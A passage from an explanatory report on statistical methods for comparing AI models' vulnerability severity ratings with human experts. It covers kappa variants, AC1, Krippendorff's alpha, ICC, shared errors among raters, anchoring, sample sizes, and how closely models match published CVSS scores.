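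The objection is serious for security work. Suppose the expert again calls 10 of 100 flaws urgent and the model calls none urgent. They agree in 90 cases and kappa is 0, but AC1 is 0.89, slightly higher than for the model in the second set, which found half of the urgent flaws. Studies that compare models with published CVSS scores have a similar problem, since a model can do well on some metrics by always giving the most common value.

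AC1 doesn't quite fit its own theory either. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* finds that Gwet's formula is a biased estimate of the quantity that the guessing model defines. If raters disagree only when they flip coins, the 10 disagreements in each of the two invented sets imply about 20 hard cases and 10 lucky matches. AC1's formula instead gives 50 lucky matches in the first set and 18 in the second.

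The guessing model also helps explain the dispute. The second set looks exactly like 80 obviously harmless flaws plus 20 on which both raters flipped a coin, with 5 cases in each of the four combinations of ratings. If so, all five shared "urgent" ratings were luck. Whether this is good agreement depends on how much credit the AI deserves for the 80 easy flaws. A team that wants to clear harmless reports out of its queue should give it a lot, but for a team that relies on it to catch dangerous flaws, the 80 should count for very little and AC1 is the more misleading number.

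Both teams would learn more from measuring agreement on each answer separately. In the second set, the model agreed with the expert on 5 of the 10 flaws the expert called urgent and on 85 of the other 90. Neither figure requires an estimate of chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* notes that nobody observes chance agreement directly, because it always depends on an assumption about how raters would behave without real agreement.

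### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats "high" against "critical" as just as bad as "low" against "critical". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, fixed this by giving each kind of disagreement its own penalty:

κw = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The observed penalty is the sum of each table cell's penalty multiplied by the share of cases in that cell. The expected penalty is the same sum, calculated with the shares that unrelated raters would produce. Matches have a penalty of 0. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels separating the two ratings, so a three-level disagreement has three times the penalty of a one-level disagreement. Quadratic weights square that number, so the three-level disagreement has nine times the penalty.

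For the same diagnoses in the neurologists' table, ordinary kappa is 0.21, linear weighted kappa is 0.38 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.52. A report that gives a weighted kappa without naming the weights therefore omits essential information. According to the York notes, Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set the weights, although in practice people probably use their software's default.

The default may not suit severity ratings. On a four-level scale, quadratic weights give a one-level miss 89% of the credit for a perfect match, and linear weights give it 67%. In the geospatial study, the raters disagreed most about how easy the AI models were to access and deploy. All of those disagreements were one-level misses at the same boundary, and quadratic weighted kappa was still 0.912. If confusing high with critical has serious consequences, the evaluator should set a heavier penalty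 for that error before seeing the results. AC1 also has a weighted version, AC2. *PrivDev* (2026), which matches data types in software to a privacy vocabulary, uses AC2 with quadratic weights.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss (1971), in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended the idea to larger groups. Every case needs the same number of ratings, but different people can supply them. For one case with n raters, of whom n₁ choose the first answer, n₂ the second and so on, the share of rater pairs that match is

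P = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

If three of five analysts rate a flaw high and two rate it critical, P is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.40. Fleiss' kappa averages P over all cases and uses that average as Po in the usual formula. To get Pe, it squares each answer's share of all ratings and adds the results.

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, two randomly chosen participants would match on scope ratings 52% of the time. But the split was about 60/40 on every flaw, so chance agreement is also 52%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, is about zero. Participants' answers on scope were almost unrelated to which flaw they were rating.

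**Krippendorff's alpha** can handle gaps in the data, which are common in vulnerability records. One CVE may have scores from the vendor, the NVD and CISA, while another has only the vendor's. Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with unordered answers, ordered levels or numeric scores, as long as the evaluator chooses a suitable measure of distance between ratings. It discards every case that has only one rating. Now that the NVD has stopped routinely adding a second score, an alpha for recent CVEs might describe only the minority that someone chose to score again.

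For the two invented sets, alpha is 0.80 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa, and it has the same prevalence problem. The two measures differ slightly because alpha averages how often the two raters use each label before it computes chance agreement, and it makes a small correction for sample size. When the model never labels a case "urgent", for example, kappa is 0 and alpha is about −0.05. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, states that alpha equals Cohen's kappa when two raters label every case, which isn't quite right.

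### Numeric scores

For CVSS scores from 0 to 10, evaluators can use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the flaws instead of differences between ratings of the same flaw:

ICC = V(flaws) / [V(flaws) + V(raters) + V(error)]

V(raters) is the variance that comes from some raters scoring higher than others on average, and V(error) is the variance from everything else. James lists six common forms of the ICC. The formula above is for absolute agreement. A second form, for consistency, leaves out V(raters), so a constant gap between raters doesn't affect it.

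Suppose a model's score is always exactly one point above the expert's. The consistency ICC and the ordinary correlation are both 1.00, but the absolute-agreement ICC depends on how much the flaws in the sample vary in severity. If their standard deviation is 2 points, V(flaws) is 4 and V(raters) is 0.5, so the ICC is 0.89. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, V(flaws) is 0.25 and the ICC falls to 0.33. The model scores one point too high in both samples, and reporting the average difference in points would show this.

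Other forms of the ICC measure the reliability of several raters' average score. If single ratings have an ICC of 0.60, the average of three has an ICC of about 0.82. Quoting 0.82 is fine if the organization will average three ratings for each flaw, but it overstates how reliable any one rating is. Every form of the ICC also treats two scores of 8.8 as a perfect match, even if they come from contradictory vectors.

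### Too high or too low

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator compares two models' ratings of 100 flaws with an expert's. The expert rated 25 flaws at each level from low to critical. One model rates 30 flaws one level too high and the rest correctly.

| Expert's level | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Model: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
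| High | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The other model is a level too high in 15 cases and a level too low in 15.

| Expert's level | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Model: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Both models have 70% exact agreement and 100% agreement within one level. Both have a kappa of 0.60, a linear weighted kappa of 0.76 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88. Their AC1 and alpha are also about 0.60.

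The two models would cause different problems for a company that used them. The first sends 35 flaws to the critical queue, including all 25 that belong there, but the other 10 waste the time of whoever handles emergencies. The second sends the right number, 25, but 5 of them are only high, and 5 critical flaws go to the queue below, where they stay open for longer.

Contrary to what James writes, weighted kappa with linear or quadratic weights captures only the size of a disagreement, not its direction. It penalizes a rating one level too high exactly as much as a rating one level too low. An evaluator could set different penalties for ratings that are too high and too low, but a single number would still mix the direction of the errors with how many there were.

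The remedy is to number the levels and subtract the expert's level from the model's in each case. The average of these differences is the signed error, which is +0.30 levels for the first model and 0 for the second. An average of zero can hide errors that cancel out, so the report should also give the shares of ratings that are too high and too low. The average also treats every step between levels as equal, which is another reason to publish the full table. Warrens (2014) makes the related point that, when kappa is used with three or more categories, separate figures for each category are more informative than a single coefficient.

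The neurologists' data show a lean of this kind among human experts. They disagreed about 85 of the Winnipeg patients, and in 70 of those cases the Winnipeg neurologist gave the more certain diagnosis. On average, that neurologist was half a class closer to "certain". Much of the disagreement came from this lower threshold for the diagnosis, which the low kappa of 0.21 does not reveal. Training or clearer definitions might fix a difference in thresholds more easily than confusion about individual patients.

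### What "substantial agreement" means

Many papers describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch introduced for an example involving neurologists. Negative values are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. They did not derive them from the consequences of errors in any field.

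The labels also vary by source. The York notes use almost the same ranges but say "good" instead of "substantial" and "poor" instead of "slight". An evaluator could also change the label by merging rating levels. In an example from the notes, a doctor and a health visitor each rated the health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 with all four levels, 0.19 after merging "poor" with "fair", and 0.31 after also merging "good" with "excellent", which moved the same ratings from "slight" to "fair" agreement.

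Some evaluators also apply the labels to AC1, which makes the agreement sound stronger. For *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate events in videos, a second annotator checked the quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". The annotators agreed in 91% of cases, and AC1 was 0.879, which the paper calls "substantial to near-perfect". If each decision was either accept or reject and both annotators accepted equally often, those figures imply a kappa of very roughly 0.55 to 0.7. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the Landis and Koch labels for AC1, and a review of agreement methods in radiology, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, gives the same advice.

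Whether a model is good enough depends on what the company will do with the ratings, so the company can't judge this from a verbal label. A kappa of 0.65 may be fine for sorting a backlog but far too low for closing reports without human review. A better benchmark for a model's kappa is the kappa between two experts on the same flaws, calculated with the same measure.

### How to put an interval on the figure

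A different sample of flaws would have given a different kappa. The York notes give a simple standard error for a sample of n cases:

SE = √[Po(1 − Po)] / [(1 − Pe)√n]

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below kappa to 1.96 above. For the first invented set, the standard error is 0.06 and the interval is 0.68 to 0.92. For the second, the standard error is 0.167 and the interval is 0.12 to 0.77. Even with 100 cases and 90% agreement, the evaluator can't tell whether agreement beyond chance in the second set is almost absent or fairly strong, because only a few flaws were urgent. Adding more harmless flaws to the sample would help little.

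Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) showed in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* that the simple formula, though convenient, is wrong and usually gives intervals that are too wide. Their corrected formula uses the individual cells of the table as well as the totals. It leaves the first interval unchanged and narrows the second to 0.16–0.73.

A program can calculate an interval for any of these measures by bootstrapping. It draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates kappa for the new sample. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Whose Safety?* used 2,000 repetitions. If many flaws come from the same product, the program should draw whole products instead of single flaws, because a model may make the same mistake on every flaw in a product.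 Neither method accounts for the choice of expert, and a different expert could give a kappa well outside the interval.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the main security risks of applications that use language models, largely by practitioner vote. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared this ranking with one they derived from 6,639 incident records. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with an especially wide 90% interval, from −0.16 to 0.57.

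The collection of incidents was large, but kappa compared the positions of risks in the two rankings, and only 17 of the 20 risks had enough data for that. The incident-based positions were also uncertain, and most had a plausible range of ten places or more. Lambros and Wilson conclude that agreement is weak, but the interval is also compatible with no agreement and with what Landis and Koch would call moderate agreement. It would be safer to say that the comparison didn't settle how well the experts' ranking matches the incident-based one.

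### Choosing a measure

No measure of agreement can reveal an error that the model and the expert share. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows why for yes-or-no answers. When every rater is wrong, the data are the same as if the opposite answer were true and every rater were right. If the goal is only to describe agreement, the choice of measure depends largely on the type of judgment.

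| Judgment | Suitable measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as whether a bug is real | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately |
| One answer is very common | Kappa and AC1 together | All the cell counts |
| One CVSS metric with unordered values, such as scope | Cohen's kappa | How often each rater chose each value |
| Severity level | Weighted kappa, with weights fixed in advance | Full table, signed error, shares too high and too low |
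| Several raters, same number for each case | Fleiss' kappa (unordered answers) | How the raters split on each case |
| Several raters, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | How many cases had two or more ratings |
| CVSS score from 0 to 10 | ICC for absolute agreement, single rating | Average signed and unsigned difference in points |

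## How should a model be compared with experts who disagree with each other?

An evaluator should have several experts rate the same flaws independently, then check whether the model agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. The evaluator should not aim for full agreement, because a perfect model would disagree with an expert whenever the expert is wrong. A near-perfect score against one expert may mean that the model makes the same mistakes as that expert.

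### How expert error limits agreement

Suppose two raters decide whether reported bugs are real. The first is right with probability p and the second with probability q, and one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If errors are independent, two experts who are each 80% accurate are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. A model that is 90% accurate agrees with each expert in 74% of cases, and a perfect model in 80%. Agreeing with each expert more often than they agree with each other therefore suggests that a model is more accurate than they are, as long as the errors are independent.

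Weak experts also make it hard to tell models apart. If an expert is right 80% of the time, a model that is ten points more accurate than another will agree with the expert six points more often. The gap shrinks to two points if the expert is right 60% of the time, and if the expert flips a coin, every model scores 50%.

With four severity levels, two raters can both be wrong and still disagree. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong levels, two experts who are each right 80% of the time match about 65% of the time, compared with 68% when there are only two levels. A perfect model still matches each expert 80% of the time.

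Nobody knows the experts' true accuracy, but *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on it from how often the experts agree. The derivation assumes that one expert being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Two experts with the same accuracy a must then agree in at least a² of cases, so a is at most about the square root of their agreement rate. For the pair who agree 68% of the time, the limit is 82%, slightly above their true accuracy of 80%. If two security professionals agree on about six flaws in ten, as the studies of severity levels suggest, the limit is about 77%. Even a perfect model would then match the average professional on at most about 77% of flaws.

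The same arithmetic can be used to check high scores. Without shared mistakes, a model can reach 89% agreement only with experts who are at least 89% accurate, and two such experts would agree with each other on at least 79% of the flaws (0.89²). Firms that reproduce each flaw before rating it may well agree that often. An evaluator could find out by having a second firm rate the same flaws. If the two firms agreed on only 65%, the model and its graders would probably be sharing mistakes, or the graders would be relying on the model's answers.

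### When raters make the same mistakes

These calculations depend heavily on the independence assumption. Throughout the table, the expert is 80% accurate and the judgment is yes or no.

| Model's accuracy | Where the model goes wrong | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nowhere | 80% |
| 90% | Independently of the expert | 74% |
| 90% | Only on cases the expert also gets wrong | 90% |
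| 80% | Independently of the expert | 68% |
| 80% | On exactly the same cases as the expert | 100% |

Ranked by agreement, the model that copies the expert's mistakes comes first and the perfect model only third.

Xu and colleagues also use agreement with human labels as a lower limit on a model's accuracy. This works only if, when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Under that assumption, they found that several models for language tasks were very probably more accurate than the average human annotator. The assumption is doubtful when a vulnerability's description misleads both people and models. If everyone chooses "network" because the description says "remote attackers", their agreement doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

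Shared errors can make a panel of AI models much less accurate than it would be if its members erred independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. Given each model's error rates and the difficulty of the items, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

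Kohli summarizes the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and r = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key is a majority opinion. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

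A second model's agreement is a weak check on the first, particularly if both are accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. These findings don't carry over directly to human experts, but analysts who read the same short description or learned the same convention can also make the same mistakes.

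### Voting, discussion and weighting

**Majority vote** is the simplest way to combine experts. If three independent experts are each 80% accurate, their majority is correct 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such experts, the figure is 94.2%. The perfect model's agreement with the majority rises by the same amount, so the evaluator can more easily tell good models from mediocre ones.

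A majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when most raters are wrong, as most surveyed CVSS users were about scope on the cross-site scripting flaws. If 40% of raters are right, a vote of three would be right about 35% of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often. When experts rate severity, there may be no majority, because three experts may choose three different levels. Taking the middle level is sensible, provided the evaluator chooses this rule in advance.

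Voting also hides how close the vote was, which affects scores. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) predict that if three of five experts choose an answer, another expert from the same pool will choose it about 60% of the time. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled and three others had read separately. The other three matched the five 95% of the time on average when the five were unanimous, but matched the majority only 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

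The split cases also made weak models look good. For spotting medical devices in the images, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on unanimous cases, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored more than 0.22 lower. (F1 combines the share of real findings a reader catches with the share of reported findings that are real.) On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76. An average over all the cases would have obscured the large gap on the unanimous ones. For severity ratings, the evaluator should likewise report the model's agreement separately for unanimous and contested flaws.

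**Discussion to consensus** lets experts correct their ratings when only one of them has noticed something important. If one analyst points out that the attacker already needs a root token, the others can check this and change their ratings, whereas in a vote they would outnumber that analyst. The risk is that the most senior or most confident person decides for everyone. The experts should write down their own ratings before they talk, and the evaluator should keep them, because ratings after a discussion no longer show how much the experts disagreed. Some projects instead send disputed cases to a single adjudicator. Elangovan and colleagues advise treating that person's answer as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

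**Estimating each rater's accuracy** is possible even without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records in which the true answer was unavailable. In outline, it works like this:

1. Make a first guess at the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the supposed truth is "low", "medium" and so on.
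3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that analyst A is right 90% of the time and analysts B and C 60%. A says a bug is real, and B and C say it isn't. If real and false reports are equally common, the odds that the bug is real are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1, so A's judgment outweighs the other two.

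The standard version assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If two analysts share a wrong habit, their agreement can cause the method to rate them as more accurate and mark down the colleague who disagrees. In Kohli's tests, this method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. *JABER* (2026) tries to address this directly by jointly estimating whether an existing label is correct and whether persistent shared biases are present.

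Whatever the method, the evaluator can drop one expert at a time and see whether the result changes. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding mistakes in image datasets, did this with three experts whose agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42). Removing any one of them gave labels that agreed with the full panel's at a kappa of 0.87 to 0.95. Some of this agreement is expected because both experts on each reduced panel also sat on the full one, so a panel of new experts would be a harder test.

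### Keeping the disagreement

All of these methods produce one answer per flaw, though a careful expert would sometimes accept two. For stored cross-site scripting, a rater may think that both "none" and "required" are defensible values for user interaction but has to choose one, so the record doesn't show that they would also have accepted the other.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when evaluators ignore that a question can have more than one reasonable answer. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater picks one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Two raters with the same response set can make different forced choices. A model may then lose points when its response set matches the humans' but its forced choice differs, or gain points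 when its forced choice matches but its response set differs.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text is toxic or factually consistent. On toxicity, the model that agreed best with people's forced choices was 30% less consistent with human judgments in deciding what to filter out than the best model, which had ranked seventh of eight on forced choices. Because the existing datasets contained only forced choices, the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and they varied that assumption. Their result shows that ranking models by forced choices can favor the wrong model, but how often this happens with real human response sets is less certain.

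Their first recommendation is to tell raters what to do when two answers seem reasonable. CVSS has a partial rule, which is to assume a reasonable worst case, but raters still have to agree on what is reasonable. Where no clear rule exists, experts can mark every acceptable level, and a model that chooses "high" on a flaw marked "high or critical" has made no error. If an evaluator has already made experts pick a single level, it can collect both that choice and all acceptable levels on a small subset to learn how people break ties. In their experiments, about 100 such cases worked almost as well as collecting all acceptable levels for every case.

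If only forced choices are available, the evaluator can still compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of the experts' answers. Suppose three of five experts rate a flaw high and two rate it critical. One model answers "high" on all ten runs, and another answers "high" six times and "critical" four times. Both models give the majority's answer most often, but only the second reproduces the experts' 60–40 split. The second model is useful if the company wants to send contested flaws to a human, but the first may be better if the company needs one stable rating for each flaw.

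### Could the model replace one of the experts?

A company may care less about the model's score than about whether the model could replace an analyst on the panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. The test needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

1. Set one expert aside.
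2. For each case, count how many of the remaining experts agree with the model and how many agree with the absent expert. Whichever has the higher count wins the case, and equal counts are a tie.
3. Calculate the share of cases in which the model wins or ties, and the same share for the expert.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
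5. Repeat for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the model passes. Suppose that over 100 flaws the model wins 15 cases, the absent expert wins 20, and 65 are ties. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 80% and the expert's is 85%. The model passes this comparison with the allowance of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues suggest for trusted experts (p is about 0.007), but fails with the 0.1 they suggest for crowdworkers. A larger allowance for more expensive raters makes sense when the aim is to save money. But a security team should choose a much smaller allowance for a queue in which one missed critical flaw can cost more than a year of analysts' time. The procedure permits this as long as the team explains its choice.

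Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. A security evaluator should expect similar differences between CVSS metrics and test each metric separately.

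Skewed answers can make the test too easy to pass, much as they inflate percent agreement. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs across the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare answers more weight. They also warn that choosing weak human raters can help a model pass, so a report should describe who the raters were and how well they agreed.

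The original test requires the same people to rate a shared set of cases, which is awkward when several firms each review different findings. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human ratings for each case, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after, repeating this many times on resampled cases. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by no more than 0.04.

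Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each used its best prompt. The outcome depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness where the humans had an alpha of 0.90. One image dataset also had established correct answers. Nine setups were at least as accurate on it as the average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate setups did. This is good evidence that the test measures something real, though recognizing everyday objects is very different from judging exploits.

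Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the humans' alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. By that standard, the scope ratings in the CVSS survey would be unusable, since their chance-corrected agreement is near zero. The test also needs three ratings per case, and most CVEs have only one or two in public vulnerability records, so someone would have to commission the rest. The test can't rule out a bias that the model and all the humans share. Omar and colleagues say every test that relies on human ratings has this limitation, but when they simulated such a bias, the test still seldom passed models that were worse than the humans.

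### Experts who see the model's answer

These comparisons don't work if the experts have already read the model's rating, because people tend to stay close to a number or label they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions while they labeled deliberately ambiguous material. It leaves open whether experts would be less susceptible. Security professionals might be, especially when they have a working exploit in front of them, but a suggestion could still sway them, particularly on a borderline choice between high and critical.

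A small amount of anchoring can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a model and an expert would agree on 68% of cases if they judged independently. If the expert instead accepts the model's answer without judging the case 30% of the time, the observed agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.68 ≈ 78%. If the expert accepts half of the answers this way, it is 84%.

The evaluator can avoid anchoring experts by collecting their ratings before revealing the model's. Hiding the severity field may not be enough, because a report that opens with "allows complete takeover of the server" implies the rating. Instead of the report, the evaluator can give experts the code, the steps to reproduce the flaw and neutral facts about the product. If a company wants to keep its normal process, it can hide the model's rating for a random half of the findings. The difference in agreement between the halves estimates how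 much the rating anchored the experts.

### Which cases the experts review

Experts often review only what the model flagged. Suppose a model marks 100 of 1,000 bug reports as real, and experts confirm 90 of those. The 90% figure would be the same whether the other 900 reports contained no real bugs or 300. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects whether a case gets checked.

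To estimate how many real bugs the model rejected, the evaluator also has experts review a random sample of the rejected reports. If they find 2 real bugs in a sample of 100 from 900 rejected reports, the best estimate is 18 missed bugs, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 63. Because a small sample gives only a rough estimate, rejected cases may deserve more of the experts' time than accepted ones. A model that searches source code doesn't leave a list of rejected cases, so the evaluator needs software with flaws that other people have already found and the model hasn't seen.

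Reviewing only one severity level causes a subtler distortion. When experts check only the flaws a model rated critical, they can agree or lower the rating but can't raise it, so every disagreement looks like exaggeration by the model. The section on statistics described an invented model whose ratings were one level too high in 15 cases and one level too low in 15. Experts who saw only its 25 critical ratings would agree with 20 and lower 5. They would report 80% agreement and a tendency to overrate, although the model's overall agreement was 70% and it overrated no more often than it underrated. They would also never see the 5 critical flaws that the model had rated "high".

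A sample should therefore include every severity level the model uses. The evaluator can review proportionally more critical flaws, as long as they correct for that in the overall figure. If agreement is 95% on critical flaws and 80% on medium ones, a sample split evenly between them gives an overall figure of 87.5%. In a queue with one critical flaw for every nine medium ones, the correct figure is 81.5%.

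### How many cases are enough?

For independent cases, the usual approximation for a 95% interval of plus or minus E around an agreement rate P gives

n = 1.96² × P(1 − P) / E²

With P = 0.89 and E = 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.0979 / 0.0025, or about 150. An evaluator who wants the same precision separately for low, medium, high and critical flaws needs about 150 of each, or 600 in all. If critical flaws are rare, it is better to sample each level separately than to draw from all the findings at random. For example, if 5% of the findings are critical, a random sample would need about 3,000 findings to include 150 critical ones.

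Lower agreement needs more cases, because P(1 − P) is largest at 50%. A comparison between raters needs more still.

| Aim | Independent cases |
|---|---|
| 89% agreement, plus or minus 5 points | About 150 |
| 89% agreement, plus or minus 3 points | About 420 |
| 70% agreement, plus or minus 5 points | About 320 |
| 89% agreement at each of four levels, plus or minus 5 points | About 600 |
| Show that a 90% accurate model agrees with an expert more often than an 80% accurate colleague does | About 560 |

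The last row assumes yes-or-no judgments with independent errors and a reference expert who is 80% accurate. The model would then agree with that expert 74% of the time, and the colleague would agree with the expert 68% of the time. With 560 shared cases, there is an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The replacement test can work with 50 to 100 cases because its allowance means the model only has to avoid being much worse than the expert.

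Flaws from the same project aren't independent, and a maintainer with firm views on severity can make them more correlated. The formula for effective votes also applies here, with k as the number of flaws per project and r as the correlation within a project. If r is 0.2, 150 flaws from 15 projects, with 10 flaws each, are equivalent to 150 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 54 independent cases. The interval around 89% widens from 5 points on each side to more than 8. Restoring the 5-point margin would take about 420 flaws from 42 such projects, or 150 flaws from 150 different projects. The second option needs far fewer ratings, but each expert would have to learn a new piece of software for every flaw.

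## How closely do language models match published CVSS scores?

In the studies so far, models given only a prompt matched the published severity level for little more than half of the flaws at best. A small model trained on past scores reached about 70%. The models tend to overrate severity, calling too many flaws critical and very few low. Most of these results come from GPT-5 or older models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

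### Accuracy on each CVSS metric

Alam and colleagues introduced an early test, CTIBench, in 2024. They gave models the descriptions of 1,000 CVEs, with no worked examples, and measured how far the models' scores were from the published ones. Jafarikhah and colleagues later tested six models on more than 31,000 CVEs published since 2019. They included two worked examples in the prompt and asked models to choose a value for each of the eight metrics instead of giving a score. They left out the CVE numbers, which models could have used to recall the published vectors.

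A model can get many of these choices right without reading the description. In this dataset, about 84% of the flaws have attack complexity "low", so a program that always answers "low" is right 84% of the time. To see what a model adds to this majority-answer baseline, an evaluator can calculate how much of the remaining gap it closes:

Share of possible improvement = (accuracy − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

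The formula has the same form as kappa but uses the baseline instead of chance agreement. The table shows the results for GPT-5, which had the highest average accuracy of the six models.

| Metric | Always the commonest answer | GPT-5 | Share of possible improvement | Range of the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% | 70% | 75–88% |
| Integrity | 37.30% | 78.10% | 65% | 56–75% |
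| Attack vector | 72.65% | 87.96% | 56% | 79–89% |
| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% | 56% | 56–74% |
| Availability | 39.65% | 67.95% | 47% | 51–66% |
| Privileges required | 49.51% | 71.61% | 44% | 58–70% |
| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% | 27% | 69–76% |
| Attack complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% | 5% | 78–82% |

Attack complexity is GPT-5's third-best metric by accuracy but its worst by improvement over the baseline. The other five models would all have scored higher on it by answering "low" every time. GPT-5 scored 88.95% on user interaction, only four points higher than on attack complexity, but that score reflects far more skill at predicting the label.

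Across all eight metrics, GPT-5 averaged 79% against a baseline of 57%, which is about half of the possible improvement.

### Different models miss the same entries

Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six models chose the wrong availability value for 28.7% of the CVEs. GPT-5 was wrong on 32%, so about nine in ten of its availability errors were on CVEs that every other model also got wrong. The overlap figures may not be exact, since they also report that all six models missed attack complexity on 17.9% of the CVEs, which is more than the 15.3% they report for GPT-5 alone.

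Because the models shared so many errors, combining them helped little. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier to merge the six answers and kept the best one for each metric. On held-out data, average accuracy rose from GPT-5's 78.55% to 79.54%. The largest gain was three points, on scope.

Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, found a similar overlap in the errors of two very different methods: a small language model that they trained on NVD scores, and a simple statistical classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a description. The language model got the severity level wrong for about 30% of flaws, and the classifier for about 33%. Both were wrong on 24% of flaws, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

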